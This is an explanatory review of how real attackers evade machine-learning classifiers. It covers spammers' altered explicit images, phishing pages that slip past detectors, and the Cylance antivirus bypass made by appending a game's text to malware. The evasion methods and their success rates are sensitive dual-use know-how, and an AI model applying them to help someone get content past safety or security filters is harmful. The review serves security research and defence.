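Most published defences assume that an attacker is given a natural input and may change it only within a small norm limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers, most of which cited security as their motive. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling example.

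Attackers may still prefer a subtle change, because it can go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But if no subtle change works, they can make a bigger one or start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues therefore classify attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

| Type of input | Who chooses the starting input? | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
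| Indistinguishable change | Not the attacker | Changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Not the attacker | Any change that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | Anything a person would take for a real input | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
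| Content-constrained input | The attacker | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping or a recording of someone's television screen if it keeps the stream online. Spammers often write a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A limit on the norm of the change doesn't describe either case. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change in any of the common norms.

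Attackers can also use methods that have nothing to do with machine learning. Knocking over a stop sign works in any light and is easier than the attack researchers often imagine, which is subtly altering the sign to make self-driving cars crash. A spray that overexposes a traffic camera's photograph of a number plate would also defeat a human reviewer, whereas altering the plate to confuse the camera could just lead to a human review.

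Resistance to small changes may not help against an attacker who makes larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network by drawing a line across each digit in a random position and direction. The digits remained readable, and the median number of queries needed to find an error was six. A simpler attack is to submit unaltered test images until the classifier gets one wrong. If its test error is 5%, this takes 20 attempts on average, and defences that raise test error reduce that number.

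Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, defends research on small changes as basic science. The paper bases its argument against the norm limit as a model of real attackers on a 2018 search for examples, and it accepts that a realistic example could emerge.

Spam filtering is also a repeated game. Early on, spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam. Gilmer and colleagues describe a filter that other researchers built to resist such misspellings. It could still make errors in the worst case, but it addressed what spammers were doing at the time. A defender who has seen an attack can train on examples of it, instead of having to anticipate every attack before releasing a classifier.

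### Altered images on social media

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied sexually explicit advertisements that spammers had altered to get past automatic filters. They collected 4,042,698 images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban such material. Their software looked for images that contained text or a QR code, searched the areas around people for explicit content, and then ran four widely used detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. It kept only images that at least one detector missed.

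This left 4,353 images. The table shows how spammers had altered them. The percentages add up to more than 100% because spammers used several techniques on many of the images.

| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 132 | 3.0% |
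| Transparency or overlay | 46 | 1.0% |

All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. That figure overstates how well the alterations work, because the collection leaves out every altered image that all four detectors caught. Yuan and colleagues ran a fairer test by applying five of the techniques to 250 ordinary explicit images. With suitable settings, each technique made the Google and Yahoo detectors less likely to flag the images.

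The researchers also looked for nearly imperceptible changes among the images that had evaded all four detectors, and found none. To check that their software could detect such changes, they made 200 images with a white-box attack on Yahoo's detector, and the software found 196. This is good evidence that spammers rarely used such attacks on these platforms. But a subtle change designed for one detector might not fool the other three, and the search would then have missed it.

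The spammers could have used more sophisticated methods. Yahoo had released its model publicly in 2017, so anyone could compute its gradients, and the other three companies offered their detectors as online services. But the spammers seem to have relied on a fixed set of tricks and some trial and error. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were variants of a single picture. Spammers could also reuse an image that worked, and 251 users posted one image a total of 4,171 times. Getting past a filter didn't protect the accounts for long. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved.

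Outsiders don't know what the commercial detectors were trained on, so they can't say for certain whether the altered images were rare in the training data. In the rotation test, turning a picture by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference to the detectors, but turning it by 45 degrees made explicit content much harder for them to recognise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training sets lacked pictures at such angles.

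The findings may not apply to other countries. A smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six altered advertisements. The researchers attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China.

### Phishing pages and the uncertain middle

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords or other personal data. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares the appearance of each page with the websites of known brands. If the page closely resembles a brand's site but isn't one of its real pages, the detector flags it as phishing. If the resemblance is weak, the detector accepts the page. Pages in between go to human analysts.

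Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages fell close to its decision boundary and needed manual review. The vast majority differed from every example in the training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old evasion techniques. The 100 screenshots that accompany the paper show techniques such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds.

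This suggests that unfamiliar inputs cause many real errors, but it doesn't show that attackers sought them out. A phisher who copies a little-known brand, or designs a page badly, may produce something unlike the training data without trying to fool a classifier. The 9,000 pages also don't represent all evasions. If a detector sends only uncertain cases to analysts, they never see the phishing pages it confidently classifies as legitimate.

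Phishers probably can't see a detector's scores. At most, they learn whether a security product blocks their page, and even that may be hard to interpret. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The response also isn't immediate, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the boundary.

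Attackers don't necessarily need an algorithm, even when they can query a detector freely. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the number of queries alone doesn't show how much time an attack takes.

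A phishing page also has to deceive people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, 2024) ran two studies with 470 participants in total. Participants recognised real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues judged most of the evasive pages they received to be poorly made, although some fooled almost all of their 126 participants. Visible changes can therefore reduce the number of people a page deceives, but a page that deceives only a few may still be worth putting online.

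Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested research detectors on 451,514 phishing pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. One detector, Phishpedia, compares logos on a page with a reference list, and it caught 74.5% of pages that imitated brands on the list. Adding about 100 newer logo images to the list of about 3,000 raised this to 88.0%, but the rate fell to 70.5% when the test included brands not on the list. Gaps in the reference data explain many of these misses, whether or not the phishers meant to exploit them.

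Ji and colleagues also reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand. For the four logo-based detectors, 35% to 76% of the misses involved visible differences from the brand's current logo or page. The most common difference for Phishpedia was an outdated logo (19.4%), followed by a changed logo background (15.7%). An outdated logo is weak evidence of a deliberate attack, since the phisher may have copied an old page.

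Some of the other pages looked very like the originals but scored just below the detector's threshold. Attackers may be learning to keep pages below the threshold, as Ji and colleagues suggest, but a good imitation that a detector misses will often score just below it even if nobody has adjusted the page. The phishers can't have tuned their pages to these detectors, because the researchers retrained the detectors for the study. They might have tuned them to commercial products that work in a similar way.

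### Harmless text in a malicious file

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network. The firm's researchers took the product apart, extracted the model and found a function that would score any file. The scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

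The model used about 7,000 features, many of them based on text in the file. The product also had a separate list of exceptions for a few dozen families of legitimate programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that text from that game might also raise a file's score in the main model, so they copied the text from the game's program file and added it to the end of a known hacking tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999, and the tool still ran. The same method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

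These researchers knew far more about the boundary than the spammers and phishers probably did. They had white-box access, since they had the model itself and could see exact scores, but they found the weakness by reading code and guessing, without computing gradients. The attack resembles Biggio and colleagues' experiments with PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords. The altered files were probably very rare in the training data. The model had been trained on both malware and games, but few people would have had a reason to attach a game's text to malware.

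Later attackers would not have needed this knowledge. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the method on any program file they had. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests. The company released a patch within days, but the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use similar tricks on the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that its method still worked on the home edition.

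*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a deployed malware detector by using gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. It notes that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the best one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see the model and the systems aren't built to answer their queries. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require neither knowledge nor queries.

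### Evasions that nobody records

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)." The 2026 paper on intrusion detectors still cites their finding.

The absence of reports is weak evidence, because operators can't report evasions they don't notice and may keep quiet about those they do. A recovered file or image also doesn't necessarily show how the attacker made it, since the attacker could have chosen where to add noise or text by calculation or by trial and error.

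Public records also contain many attacks by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one category, academics without malicious intent had attacked realistic or even commercial systems, so it was unclear who would carry out such an attack in practice. The AI Incident Database includes Skylight Cyber's report on Cylance.

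Surveys can uncover some unpublished cases. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners about security incidents, including ones the media had not covered. It also cites earlier interviews with 15 practitioners that found evidence of rudimentary attacks. But respondents can describe only what they or their colleagues noticed.

Field collections have gaps too. Ji and colleagues started with 15.7 million reported phishing addresses but could open only 39% of them, mostly because many had already gone offline. The list also left out pages that nobody had reported. A company could avoid some of these gaps by checking a random sample of the inputs its classifier accepted, but the sample would have to be very large if evasions are rare.
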